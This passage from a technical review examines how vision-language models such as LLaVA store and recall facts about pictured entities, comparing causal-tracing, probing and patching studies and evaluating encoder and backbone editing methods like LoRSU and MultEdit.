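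LoRSU tends to choose different weights in different sessions. Panos and colleagues compared each pair of sessions and found that, of all the weights chosen in either one, an average of 18.5 to 23.7 per cent were chosen in both, depending on the dataset. Two random selections of 10 per cent would share about 5 per cent by that measure. The researchers argue that the separation lets the encoder learn a new task without interfering with earlier ones, and that the overlap prevents forgetting because completely separate selections would move more of the pretrained weights away from their original values. Separation reduces overwriting, but it doesn't guarantee separate effects, because the encoder still processes every picture with all its weights, including those chosen for traffic signs.

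### Which layers to change

LoRSU changes every layer of the encoder. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, tested narrower edits on image classifiers with the same kind of architecture. They took 100 photographs of volleyball that a 12-layer classifier had labelled as basketball and corrected the errors one at a time, each time fine-tuning either the MLPs or the attention in three neighbouring layers. Editing the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting similar photographs and preserving unrelated predictions. Attention edits were worse at preserving unrelated predictions.

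On Yang and colleagues' wider benchmark, most methods corrected the chosen picture almost every time, but combining generality with locality was harder. They tested locality on 2,071 pictures near the classifier's decision boundary, because most ordinary test pictures are too easy to reveal the damage caused by an edit.

These results suggest that the later-middle MLPs are a sensible place to start, but the layer numbers may not carry over to a vision-language model. A classifier's final features only have to determine a class label, whereas a connector passes on detail from every patch, any of which a later question may depend on. The warning about attention may not carry over either. In LoRSU's test on home activities, adding two attention heads per layer to the update raised accuracy from 64.2 to 72.1 per cent and lowered it by only 0.3 points on the generated pictures. However, LoRSU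 learned low-rank changes from many frames, whereas Yang and colleagues trained whole attention blocks on a single picture.

### Repairing a class of errors or changing one fact

Shared features help a broad repair but harm a narrow edit. If x₂ in the example is another dim frame of someone washing dishes, moving it 80 per cent as far is the intended effect. This is how a few dozen examples per activity can improve accuracy on thousands of new frames. But if x₂ is the CN Tower and the edit concerns only the Space Needle, the same movement is a harmful side effect.

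The evidence supports updating the encoder to correct classes of misperception, such as errors on images from a particular camera or of a particular type. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) also addressed a class of failures in *Robust CLIP*, where they fine-tuned CLIP's image embeddings to resist pictures that an attacker has altered to mislead the model. The evidence for repairing everyday errors is narrower, since Panos and colleagues (2024) worked with two vision-language models and based their conclusions mainly on home activities and traffic signs.

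There is much less evidence on single changes. A literature search found no editor from 2025 or 2026 designed to change one fact or one recognition in the encoder of a full vision-language model, though one may exist. Among recent editors, *DualEdit* edits visual and textual features at different layers, *ReasonEdit* (2026) uses human explanations and selected multimodal embeddings, and *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) supplies edits as visual examples in context and keeps the backbone frozen.

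LoRSU with the contrastive loss can't be run on a single captioned picture. With N = 1, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1, so the loss and its gradient are zero. The editor would have to add other captions for contrast, and probably other pictures whose encodings should stay the same. Editing the encoder this way could in principle correct a misidentification, but not a fact stored in the backbone.

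The closest direct evidence on narrow edits comes from the four-model experiment by Wu and colleagues described earlier. Fine-tuning encoder weights in Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 badly disturbed their answers about other pictures. Plain fine-tuning is a crude way to edit, and a selective method might do better, but nobody appears to have tried one on single identities.

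## Causal tracing in LLaVA and the edit built on it

Correcting a fact stored in the language backbone requires choosing which of its 32 layers to change, and Basu and colleagues tried to base that choice on measurement. They traced which layers of LLaVA-7B matter when it answers a factual question about a picture and found that a few very early ones do. They then built MultEdit, an editor that changes one of those layers. Its edits did well on their tests, but it is much less certain that this was because the tracing had found where the facts are stored.

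### Questions with a marked phrase

The tracing method requires knowing which words of a question refer to the picture. Basu and colleagues therefore assembled VQA-Constraints, about 9,700 pictures with factual questions in which those words, called the visual constraint, are marked. In "Which city is this building located in?" the visual constraint is "this building". Some questions came from OK-VQA, an existing set of general-knowledge questions about pictures. Others came from two text-only sets, one on films and one on well-known people, places and companies. For these, the researchers replaced each name with a phrase such as "this director" and found a matching photograph. Another 650 questions add a condition in words, as in "Name a movie directed by this director in year 2006?"

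### Why noise on the visual tokens failed

Causal tracing began in text-only models, where the usual way to disrupt a run is to add random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the important words. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise to the four tokens of the landmark's name reduced that probability to 0.001.

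When Basu and colleagues applied causal tracing with noise to LLaVA, restoring states never brought the answer back, even across ten neighbouring layers at once. They attribute the failure to the amount of noise. A name in a text prompt usually takes up fewer than five tokens, but in LLaVA the noise has to cover all 576 visual tokens and the phrase that refers to the picture.

Attention may explain why that matters. Suppose we restore the clean MLP outputs at the position of "building". The 576 visual positions still hold noise, and attention keeps carrying it to "building" and to the end of the prompt in later layers. In the text prompt, only three other corrupted tokens remain, and the last token of the name may already hold most of the information needed for the answer.

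Later studies got noise to work. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) added noise to the image and asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a given object was present. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added noise to every visual token in five newer models, which cut their accuracy on similar yes-or-no questions to roughly chance. Both groups could measure the effect of restoring a single attention or MLP block. But Li and colleagues restored the block at a whole group of positions, and Liu and colleagues apparently at all of them, while Basu and colleagues restored one position at a time.

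Liu and colleagues also measured the difference between the raw scores of the right and wrong answers, which can reveal changes too small to see in a probability. The failure on LLaVA therefore probably came from damaging hundreds of positions and repairing only one, and the noise itself may not be the problem.

### The clean, corrupted and restored runs

Basu and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the picture alone and changing the words. Their method, MultiModalCausalTrace, runs the model three times:

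1. In the clean run, the model sees the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" The researchers record the probability of its answer O, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the photograph stays but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The model no longer needs the picture to answer, so the probability of "Seattle" should be low.
3. In the restored run, the model gets the corrupted question again, but the researchers overwrite the output of one MLP or attention block, at layer ℓ and position k, with its value from the clean run.

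The indirect effect of that block is the probability it brings back:

IE(k, ℓ) = P_restored(O; k, ℓ) − P_corrupted(O)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.60 after the researchers restore the layer 2 MLP at "building", the indirect effect is 0.58. They can also restore several neighbouring layers at once.

Earlier work had given good reasons to prefer swapped words to noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that noise corruption is highly sensitive to the noise level. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that noise can push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary input, and recommend swapping in a related word. In GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, consistent with the view that early-to-middle MLPs recall facts.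 The peak largely disappeared when the subject was swapped instead.

However, swapping the words in the question makes tracing uninformative at LLaVA's visual positions. The states there don't depend on the question, so copying them from the clean run to the corrupted one changes nothing, and the indirect effect is zero however much processing the model does there. The method also restores only backbone states, so it can't show what the encoder or the connector stores.

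### Early MLPs in the picture question

The largest effects in LLaVA-7B came from the MLPs of layers 1 to 4, at the phrase that refers to the picture. (Basu and colleagues also call these the first four layers, so their numbering may start at 1 rather than 0.) Restoring a single layer was often enough, and a window of three gave consistent results on all three sources of questions. Early attention blocks also had an effect, but a weaker one when restored one at a time. Multimodal Phi-2, a smaller model with 729 visual tokens, showed much the same pattern in its early layers.

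For comparison, the researchers traced LLaVA's text-only backbone on questions that name the subject instead of showing it. The important MLPs there were in layers 4 to 7, and windows of fewer than five layers had no significant effect. They conclude that the model retrieves facts for a question about a picture from earlier layers than for a text question, and uses less of its stored knowledge. Questions with an added textual condition needed a window of at least six layers, and the effects at the condition's words spread across early and middle layers.

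The gap between layers 1 to 4 and layers 4 to 7 is small. A five-layer window restores each layer together with four neighbours, which blurs the boundary. Text-only models also differ from each other by more than this gap. *Moir* (2026), an editing method for text-only models, finds the peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 11 in OLMo2-7B.

Swapping the words also removes different information from the two questions. The text question loses the building's name, while the picture question loses only "this building", which refers to the picture. Restoring the early MLPs at "building" might therefore only restore the meaning of the phrase, so that later layers treat the question as one about the photograph again. The model could then retrieve the name and the city much later, and the trace would look the same.

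Zhang and Nanda disregard large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL for a related reason. The first MLP of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. That may not hold for LLaVA, but a finding confined to such early layers needs checking. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) also provides direct evidence against early recall. It finds that LLaVA models fail to use their backbones' early recall of facts when an entity is pictured, although Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B show the same two sites whether the entity is named or pictured.

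Basu and colleagues drew their conclusions from changes to the text. Changing the picture instead would help to separate the two explanations. One could ask "Which city is this building located in?" about a picture of the CN Tower, and replace the early MLP outputs with those from a run on a picture of the Space Needle. "Seattle" should become more likely if those outputs carry the Space Needle's identity or city, but the answer should stay the same if they carry only the meaning of "this building", because the phrase is the same in both runs. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) introduced this kind of corruption, using pairs of semantically related images.

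### How information reaches the phrase and the answer

To follow information between positions, Basu and colleagues calculated how much attention adds to position i from position j:

a_ij = Σ_h A_ij^h (x_j W_V^h) W_O^h

The sum runs over the attention heads h of a layer. A_ij^h is the attention weight, x_j is the state at position j, and the two matrices turn that state into the head's output vector. A long vector a_ij means position j adds a lot to position i.

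The largest contributions to the last token of "this building" came from visual tokens 540 to 576, through the first attention layer. Basu and colleagues suggest that these last 36 or so tokens may summarize the picture. The largest contributions from the phrase to the end of the question came in layers 16 and 17. These were larger when the model answered correctly, but they predicted wrong answers less well than the model's confidence did. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation of right and wrong answers gets 1, the contributions scored 0.63 and confidence scored 0.76.

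If the patches run row by row, as they usually do, the last 36 tokens come from the bottom row of 24 and the right-hand half of the row above. The top of the Space Needle would rarely be there. These tokens could still describe it, because the encoder mixes information between all patches. But the calculation measures how much attention adds, and a large addition need not affect the answer. An experiment that removed those 36 tokens would provide stronger evidence.

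Other studies point to the tokens on the object. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) finds that information about an object in LLaVA is concentrated in the tokens at the object's location, and suggests that the model extracts it in middle to late layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced selected visual tokens with an average visual token before they entered the backbone. In all three models tested, both classifying and locating an object depended on the object's own tokens. Neither study tested recall of facts such as a building's city, but recalling such a fact depends on first recognizing the building. The last 36 tokens are therefore unlikely to be the only ones that carry the needed information from the image.

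In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced the image encoder, which Basu and colleagues had left out. They corrupted a picture, restored one token at one layer of CLIP, and measured how far the match between picture and caption recovered. Across 100 samples, the effect of restoring a token was almost unrelated to the token's overlap with the described object, with a correlation of 0.06. The correlation also stayed below 0.1 in six larger vision-language models.

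In one of their examples, a token that restored 72 per cent of the match had an overlap score of only 0.049, which they read as little overlap. The score is weak evidence of that because it divides the shared area by the combined area, so a patch lying entirely inside a box twenty times its size would also get 0.05. But several other influential tokens had no overlap at all. This is compatible with the results on object tokens, since information may pass through background patches inside the encoder and still end up in the object's tokens at its output. The experiment measured how well a caption matches a picture, so it doesn't show where an encoder stores the identity of a particular building.

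### Deriving the MultEdit update

MultEdit is the ROME-style edit introduced earlier. Its key k is the input to the second matrix W of an MLP at the last token of "this building". Basu and colleagues got the best results at layer 2. To find the output v that W should produce for k, the method keeps the weights fixed and minimizes −log P(O*), where O* is the new answer.

It then solves for the new matrix W′:

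minimize ‖W′k − v‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

(W′k − v)kᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0

and solving for W′ gives the form in which Basu and colleagues state the update:

W′ = (λW + vkᵀ)(λI + kkᵀ)⁻¹

This is equivalent to the simpler formula given earlier. Write D for the change W′ − W. The condition becomes

D(λI + kkᵀ) = (v − Wk)kᵀ

Because kᵀ(λI + kkᵀ) = (λ + k·k)kᵀ, the solution is D = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (λ + k·k).

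Basu and colleagues set λ to 0.01 after a grid search. If the edited key k has length 1, its output moves 1/1.01, or 99 per cent, of the way to its target. The output for another key of length 1 whose cosine with k is 0.3 moves in the same direction by 0.3/1.01, or about 30 per cent, of that distance.

Raising λ doesn't make the edit more selective. With λ = 1, the edited key moves 50 per cent of the way and the other key 15 per cent, so the unwanted shift is still 0.3 times the intended one. MultEdit is modelled on ROME, a text-only method, but its formula leaves out a term that ROME bases on keys collected from a large body of text. ROME replaces kᵀ in the update with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C is the average of kkᵀ over those keys, and adjusts the denominator to match. This steers the change away from directions that many keys share, much as the vector r protected the CN Tower in the encoder example.

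### Better answers, and the pictures left untested

Basu and colleagues tested MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when they reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 per cent. MultEdit beat fine-tuning on all three measures, whether or not the fine-tuning limited how far the weights could move. In a second test, they inserted facts about rare landmarks. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.83 on the edited question and 0.79 on rewordings, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4 per cent.

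The generality test covered new wordings but no new photographs, so an edit might fail on a picture of the Space Needle at night. The test also left out text-only questions such as "Which city is the Space Needle in?", which the model might still answer with the wrong city. That question doesn't contain the phrase whose key MultEdit edits, and the key at "Needle" may be quite different from the key at "building".

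The test of unrelated questions has a more serious gap, because Basu and colleagues report no controlled test of the edited phrase with a different picture, such as "Which city is this building located in?" with a photograph of the CN Tower. The unrelated questions came from OK-VQA and the film set, and included "What sport can you use this for?" and "Name a movie directed by this director?"

An early edit is especially likely to fail that test. At layer 2, the key at "building" reflects the word and whatever a few attention steps have added. The word is the same for every building, so the keys for two photographs may be very similar. If their cosine were 0.9 and both had length 1, the CN Tower question would receive 0.89 of the change meant for the Space Needle, and the model might start placing every building in Seattle. Such an edit could still score 0.82 on the original question and lose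 little accuracy on questions about sports and films. Some OK-VQA questions may contain matching phrases by chance, but averaging them with many others would hide the errors.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

Basu and colleagues present MultEdit as validation of the mechanism they traced. But editing the middle and late layers also worked to some extent, though less well than editing the early ones. Hase and colleagues had already found something similar in text-only models, and had tested directly whether tracing predicts how well an edit works.

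They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME to write a false answer at each of those layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if editing works best where the model stores the fact. The layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to only 94.8 per cent.

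A weakness of these percentages is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues' wider experiments answer this objection. They used four editing methods on five kinds of task, including erasing a known fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer to a prompt with noise on the subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing, but even there tracing added only about 3 points.

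Their proposed explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information from others. If early layers in LLaVA have added "Toronto" to the state at "building", an edit to a later layer can add a larger push towards "Seattle" at the same position, leaving the weights that produced the error unchanged.

This could explain why later edits in LLaVA partly succeeded. Early edits could have done better because of when information moves between tokens. Attention carries most of the information from the phrase to the end of the question in layers 16 and 17, so a change made at the phrase after those layers comes too late for most of that transfer, wherever the model stores the fact. The better results at layer 2 are therefore compatible with early storage but don't establish it.

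*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a mathematical reason why edits can work in the wrong place. It shows that a ROME-style weight edit is approximately equivalent to changing a model's internal states along a single direction. It argues that a usable direction probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along, even if those MLPs don't recall the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested optimized edits to internal states and found that edits at random locations can work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded at that location.

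Overlap between components may contribute to this in vision-language models. When Liu and colleagues restored groups of components together, the combined effect averaged only about a third of the sum of the separate effects, so much of what one component supplied was also available from others. That experiment concerned the presence of objects, but if fact recall is similarly redundant, an edit could work at any of several layers.

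Tracing is still somewhat useful for choosing the token position. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it edits there. MultEdit likewise uses the last token of "this building". Hase and colleagues tested only two text-only models and short English prompts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to LLaVA.

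### Tracing in later models and editors

Researchers have continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as *Moir* does for text-only models. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) considers only the second half of the backbone, citing the tracing results of Li and colleagues, whereas MultEdit works best at layer 2. The tracing studies behind this disagreement measured different things.

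| Study | What the researchers disturbed | What the model had to answer | Where the effects appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | The words referring to the picture | A fact about something in the picture | Early MLPs, at those words |
| Li and colleagues | The picture | Whether an object is present | Middle attention layers at the last token; MLPs at different positions by depth |
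| Liu and colleagues | All visual tokens | Whether an object is present | Middle-to-late layers for components that support correct answers |

Li and colleagues tested 500 pictures. Attention from the last token to the object rose sharply around layer 15, close to layers 16 and 17, which Basu and colleagues identified. The MLP effects shifted from the object's visual tokens in early layers to the word for the object in middle layers, and then to the last token in late layers. Basu and colleagues' method could not have detected the early effect at the visual tokens.

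Neither study of object presence can show where a model retrieves a building's city, since answering "Is there a building in the image?" doesn't require that fact. Layers chosen from such a trace may work well for changing which objects the model reports but poorly for correcting facts about those objects. A more direct way to choose a layer would be to make the same edit at each layer in turn and measure how often it works on new photographs of the Space Needle and how often it changes the answer for other buildings.

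## Late recognition of pictured entities and the facts it leaves unused

Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts about a picture in its first few layers. Later studies of similar models suggest that this is too early, because in those layers the words of the question carry little information about which building the picture shows. In these studies' account, the backbone first has to identify the Space Needle from the visual tokens and then retrieve the city. If it identifies the building late, the model may answer wrongly even though the city is stored in its weights.

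Timing matters because the backbone runs its layers in a fixed order. When a text-only model reads "Which city is the Space Needle in?", its early MLPs add stored facts to the states at the name's tokens, and attention in later layers carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. If a photograph replaces the name and the building's identity reaches the question's positions only at layer 18, the MLP of layer 4 has already processed those positions, and the model can't go back to it before producing its next token.

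### The recall gap between named and pictured entities

*Too Late to Recall* measures how much less accurately models answer factual questions when a picture replaces the entity's name. The researchers took pictures from Wikipedia, had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 factual questions about them, and asked each of 14 vision-language models to name the entity in each picture. They discarded the pictures each model misnamed and continued until it had answered 1,000 questions. For comparison, they gave the text-only language model behind each system, where one existed, the same questions with the entity named in the text. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models, with and without a prompt to reason in words first.

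| Model | Named | Pictured | Named, with reasoning | Pictured, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

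Part of the gap in the LLaVA-1.5 rows may be due to different text training. Their "named" scores come from Llama-2-chat, but LLaVA-1.5's backbone is Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking the same model about each entity by name and by picture. Their dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. On the 925 entities that LLaVA-1.5-7B could identify, its accuracy was 45.3 per cent with the name and 27.6 per cent with the picture. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell much less, from 47.6 to 43.3 per cent. When the question asked for a spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the pictured person instead, which is what one would expect if the model identified the person but had too few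 layers left to recall the fact.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families and filtered the questions more strictly. A question was kept only if the model could identify the pictured entity, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from an uninformative image such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, the models answered 84.70 per cent correctly when given the name and an uninformative image, but 42.05 per cent when given the picture without the name.

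Ashok and colleagues report an average drop of 58.95 per cent, measured from the 100 per cent that their filter guarantees, not from 84.70. One of the figures seems to be off by a point, since 100 minus 42.05 is 57.95. The fall between the two conditions, from 84.70 to 42.05, is 42.65 points, or about half. The filter also favours the named version, because it keeps only questions that the model answered correctly with the name in the prompt.

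One part of the test required no stored facts about an entity. The models saw a handwritten digit and had to add another number to it or multiply the two. Accuracy was 98.66 per cent when the question stated the digit and 31.28 per cent when only the picture showed it. Models evidently have trouble with any second step that uses something they have recognized, so the location of stored facts can't be the whole explanation.

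### When the identity reaches the question

*Too Late to Recall* uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a model's internal states, to find the layer at which a pictured entity's identity becomes available. The researchers paired each of 2,500 pictures from 50 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a factual question. At every layer, they averaged the states at the question's tokens and trained a probe to predict the picture's class. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, a newer model of the same design, the probes' accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high from the first layer.

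The researchers attribute this difference to training. They class Gemma as trained on pictures and text together from the beginning, and Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training covered more than 4 trillion tokens, far more than any LLaVA model received. This explanation is plausible, but the five models also have different encoders, connectors and backbones, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. ImageNet's classes are also categories, not individual entities, and a model may recognize a kind of animal several layers before it recognizes a particular tower.

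The probes read only the question's positions, so they don't show whether the visual tokens held the identity earlier. In LLaVA-MORE, the visual tokens often did. Cohen and colleagues froze the visual tokens by copying their states from one layer into every later layer up to about layer 20. The text positions could still read those states, but the backbone could not process them further. With the visual tokens frozen from the start, the version of LLaVA-MORE with a SigLIP encoder (a relative of CLIP) still named almost half of the entities it normally identified, and the version with a CLIP encoder named more than 30 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing and matched the other two only when the freeze began at layer 13.

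In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues ran the model on two pictures and asked it to name the subject of each. At a chosen layer, they replaced the first picture's visual-token states with those of the second. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the second subject if the swap came before about layer 20, and the first if it came later. This cutoff was around layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and layer 24 with CLIP. When the pictures showed different kinds of thing, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo, swaps up to layer 14 changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer every time. By layer 14, information from the first picture had had 13 layers to reach the question's token positions, but none of it preserved the original answer after the swap.

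The third intervention blocked attention from the text to the picture from a chosen layer through the last. Blocking the last third of the layers hardly affected identification, but blocking the second half or more destroyed it, with the sharpest change between layers 15 and 20.

Ashok and colleagues found a related pattern in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA by converting the state at the last input token into word probabilities at each layer. When the model used its knowledge successfully, the chosen answer gained probability earlier. Answers that gained most of their probability after layers 15 to 25 were often failures. This is only a correlation, but it points to the same range of layers.

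One result goes against the simplest version of the two-step account. Cohen and colleagues separated the entities that LLaVA-MORE could still identify with the visual tokens frozen before layer 5 from those that needed more layers. If late identification alone caused the recall gap, the first group should have had a smaller gap, but its gap was larger with both encoders: 18.2 points versus 15.4 with CLIP, and 18.3 versus 17.0 with SigLIP. The first group also had higher accuracy with both names and pictures, so the model probably just knew these entities better.

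Their explanation is that attention doesn't carry the identity to the question until the middle layers, even when the visual tokens already contain it. That fits the probes, which looked for the identity at the question's positions. But it doesn't explain why the early MLPs fail to retrieve the city at the visual positions. The form of the visual tokens may be the reason. *Too Late to Recall* reports that the outputs of LLaVA's connector are nearly orthogonal to the backbone's word vectors, with an average absolute cosine of 0.06 to 0.08. An MLP that learned to respond to the tokens of "Space Needle" may not respond to a vector that encodes the same building so differently.

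### Supplying the missing MLP outputs

If LLaVA fails because its early MLPs never process the name, supplying the missing outputs should repair some of its answers. *Too Late to Recall* tested this on three LLaVA models. For each model, the paper selected 100 questions that the model got wrong from the picture and its text-only counterpart got right from the name. It then ran the text-only model on the version of each question that names the entity, and copied the outputs of its early MLPs at the name's tokens into the vision-language model's early layers.

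The picture prompt has no name tokens to receive these outputs, so the researchers used gradients to choose the position where the patch would most favour the text-only model's answer. This corrected 35 per cent of the failed answers on average, while copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16 per cent. A third condition, back-patching, corrected 13 per cent by copying the model's own visual-token states from later layers into earlier ones so that the backbone could process them again.

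The patch corrected 35 per cent of the failures, which shows that LLaVA's later layers can use the output of a text-only model's early MLPs, even in the middle of a picture prompt. This is weaker evidence about why the model failed. The patch comes from a run that contained the name, so it may supply the identity, the fact or both, and would probably help a model that had failed for some other reason. The choice of position also relied on the text-only model's answer, which was always correct in this test, while random placement did not use that answer.

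Back-patching tests more directly whether recognition comes too late, because it adds no outside knowledge. It did no better than random patching, although the two copy different things. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, it moved states from layers 27–37 to layers 13–23, where they may have arrived too late to reach the early MLPs.

### Reasoning in words before answering

A model can also get a second pass through its early layers by writing the entity's name. Once written, the words "This is the Space Needle" are text tokens that pass through every layer, starting with the first. *Too Late to Recall* tests this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons before it answers. For pictures, the prompt instructed the model to describe the image, identify the entity and summarize its knowledge of the entity.

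The last two columns of the table above show that reasoning had mixed results. The gap between names and pictures shrank from 12 points to one for Pixtral-Large and from 16 to eight for LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-MORE improved by five points on both, so its gap stayed at 18. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point on pictures, which the researchers attribute to less structured responses. Gemma-3-12B started with no gap and gained six points on pictures but only one on names, so reasoning must help with something besides late identification.

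Newer models, which reason at length by default, make different errors. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions about pictured entities. On average, 76.3 per cent of the wrong answers came from identifying the wrong entity, according to a language model that read the reasoning. When the question named the entity instead, the models answered 84.9 per cent of these cases correctly. The earlier studies of the recall gap excluded such cases because they kept only entities that the model could identify. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that once a model reasons in words, identifying the entity is harder than recalling facts about it.

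Some of these models failed to retrieve the right name even though it was available. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in some attempts but not all, and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning just before its first wrong guess. Sentences that mentioned a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while general descriptions of the picture raised it by only 2.1.

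Missing knowledge can still account for most failures on harder questions. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B could name the pictured entity for 35 and 47 per cent of the queries on two benchmarks, but answered only 6 and 11 per cent correctly from the photograph. When the question included the entity's name, the model answered 8 and 14 per cent correctly, so recognition problems explain little of the shortfall.

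### Two findings about early MLPs

*Too Late to Recall* found no early recall site in LLaVA using attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to approximate the effect of restoring each MLP or attention block. This seems to contradict the trace by Basu and colleagues, in which early MLPs had the largest effect, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Basu and colleagues | *Too Late to Recall* |
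|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building"; the picture stays | Noise on the visual tokens; the question stays |
| Measure | Probability regained after restoring a block's output | Estimated effect on the whole output distribution |
| Where early blocks mattered | At the phrase "this building" | At the visual tokens in Gemma and Qwen; nowhere in the LLaVA models |
| Questions | General knowledge, films, well-known people and places | Facts about entities from Wikipedia |
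| Models | LLaVA-7B, multimodal Phi-2 | LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), LLaVA-MORE, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

The change to the input, together with the token position, could explain most of the conflict. Attribution patching scores a block at one position by

a = | Σ_d G_d (H_clean,d − H_noisy,d) |

where H is the block's output, G is the gradient of the change in the model's predictions with respect to that output, and d runs over the vector's entries. Suppose that, as suggested earlier, the layer 2 state at "building" contains little more than the meaning of the phrase. Noise on the picture then leaves the MLP's output at that position almost unchanged, the difference in brackets is close to zero, and so is the score. Replacing the phrase changes the same output completely, so restoring it can have a large effect. A single model could therefore produce both results without retrieving any city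 in its first four layers.

The picture-swapping experiment supports this reading. If the early layers had already fixed the answer at the question's positions, replacing the visual tokens at layer 14 should not have changed it so reliably. But the questions were about the subject's name, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with questions about facts.

The choice of models is unlikely to be the main cause, since both studies included a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Differences in the questions could matter a little. A question such as "What sport can you use this for?" requires the model to recognize only the kind of object, which it may do early. But Basu and colleagues found the same early pattern for questions about well-known people and places.

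Some of the conflict remains unexplained. A gradient estimate is accurate only for small changes, but the noise in *Too Late to Recall* was strong enough to change the answer. When Basu and colleagues restored individual states after adding noise, they recovered nothing at any depth, so their experiment can't confirm that only the early site is missing. The meaning of "this building" also doesn't obviously explain why tracing the picture question requires restoring fewer layers than tracing the text question. Running both methods on the same LLaVA model and questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

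There is stronger evidence for Gemma and Qwen that early MLPs matter at the visual tokens. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a prompt with a false statement about an entity, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", and then asked about that entity by name or by picture. They used only entities the model could identify and facts it knew whether the entity was named or pictured. When shown a picture, the models tended to give the stored answer. Disabling the MLPs in five neighbouring layers at the visual positions shifted the models towards the statement in the prompt. The shift was largest for early layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and for layers 9 to 14 in Ministral-3-8B.

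Yet Paraselli and colleagues also found signs of late recognition in these models. When they copied visual-token states from the second half of the backbone into the first layer (back-patching), the models gave the stored answer about as rarely as they did for named entities. They conclude that the pictured entity takes longer to reach a form that matches its name. This seems at odds with the high probe accuracy from the first layer on. The early states may be good enough for an MLP to retrieve a country, or for a trained probe to read a class, but not for attention to match the picture with a name elsewhere in the prompt. The experiments don't test this directly, and back-patching also gives the visual states extra processing, which could help for other reasons.

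### Consequences for where to edit a fact

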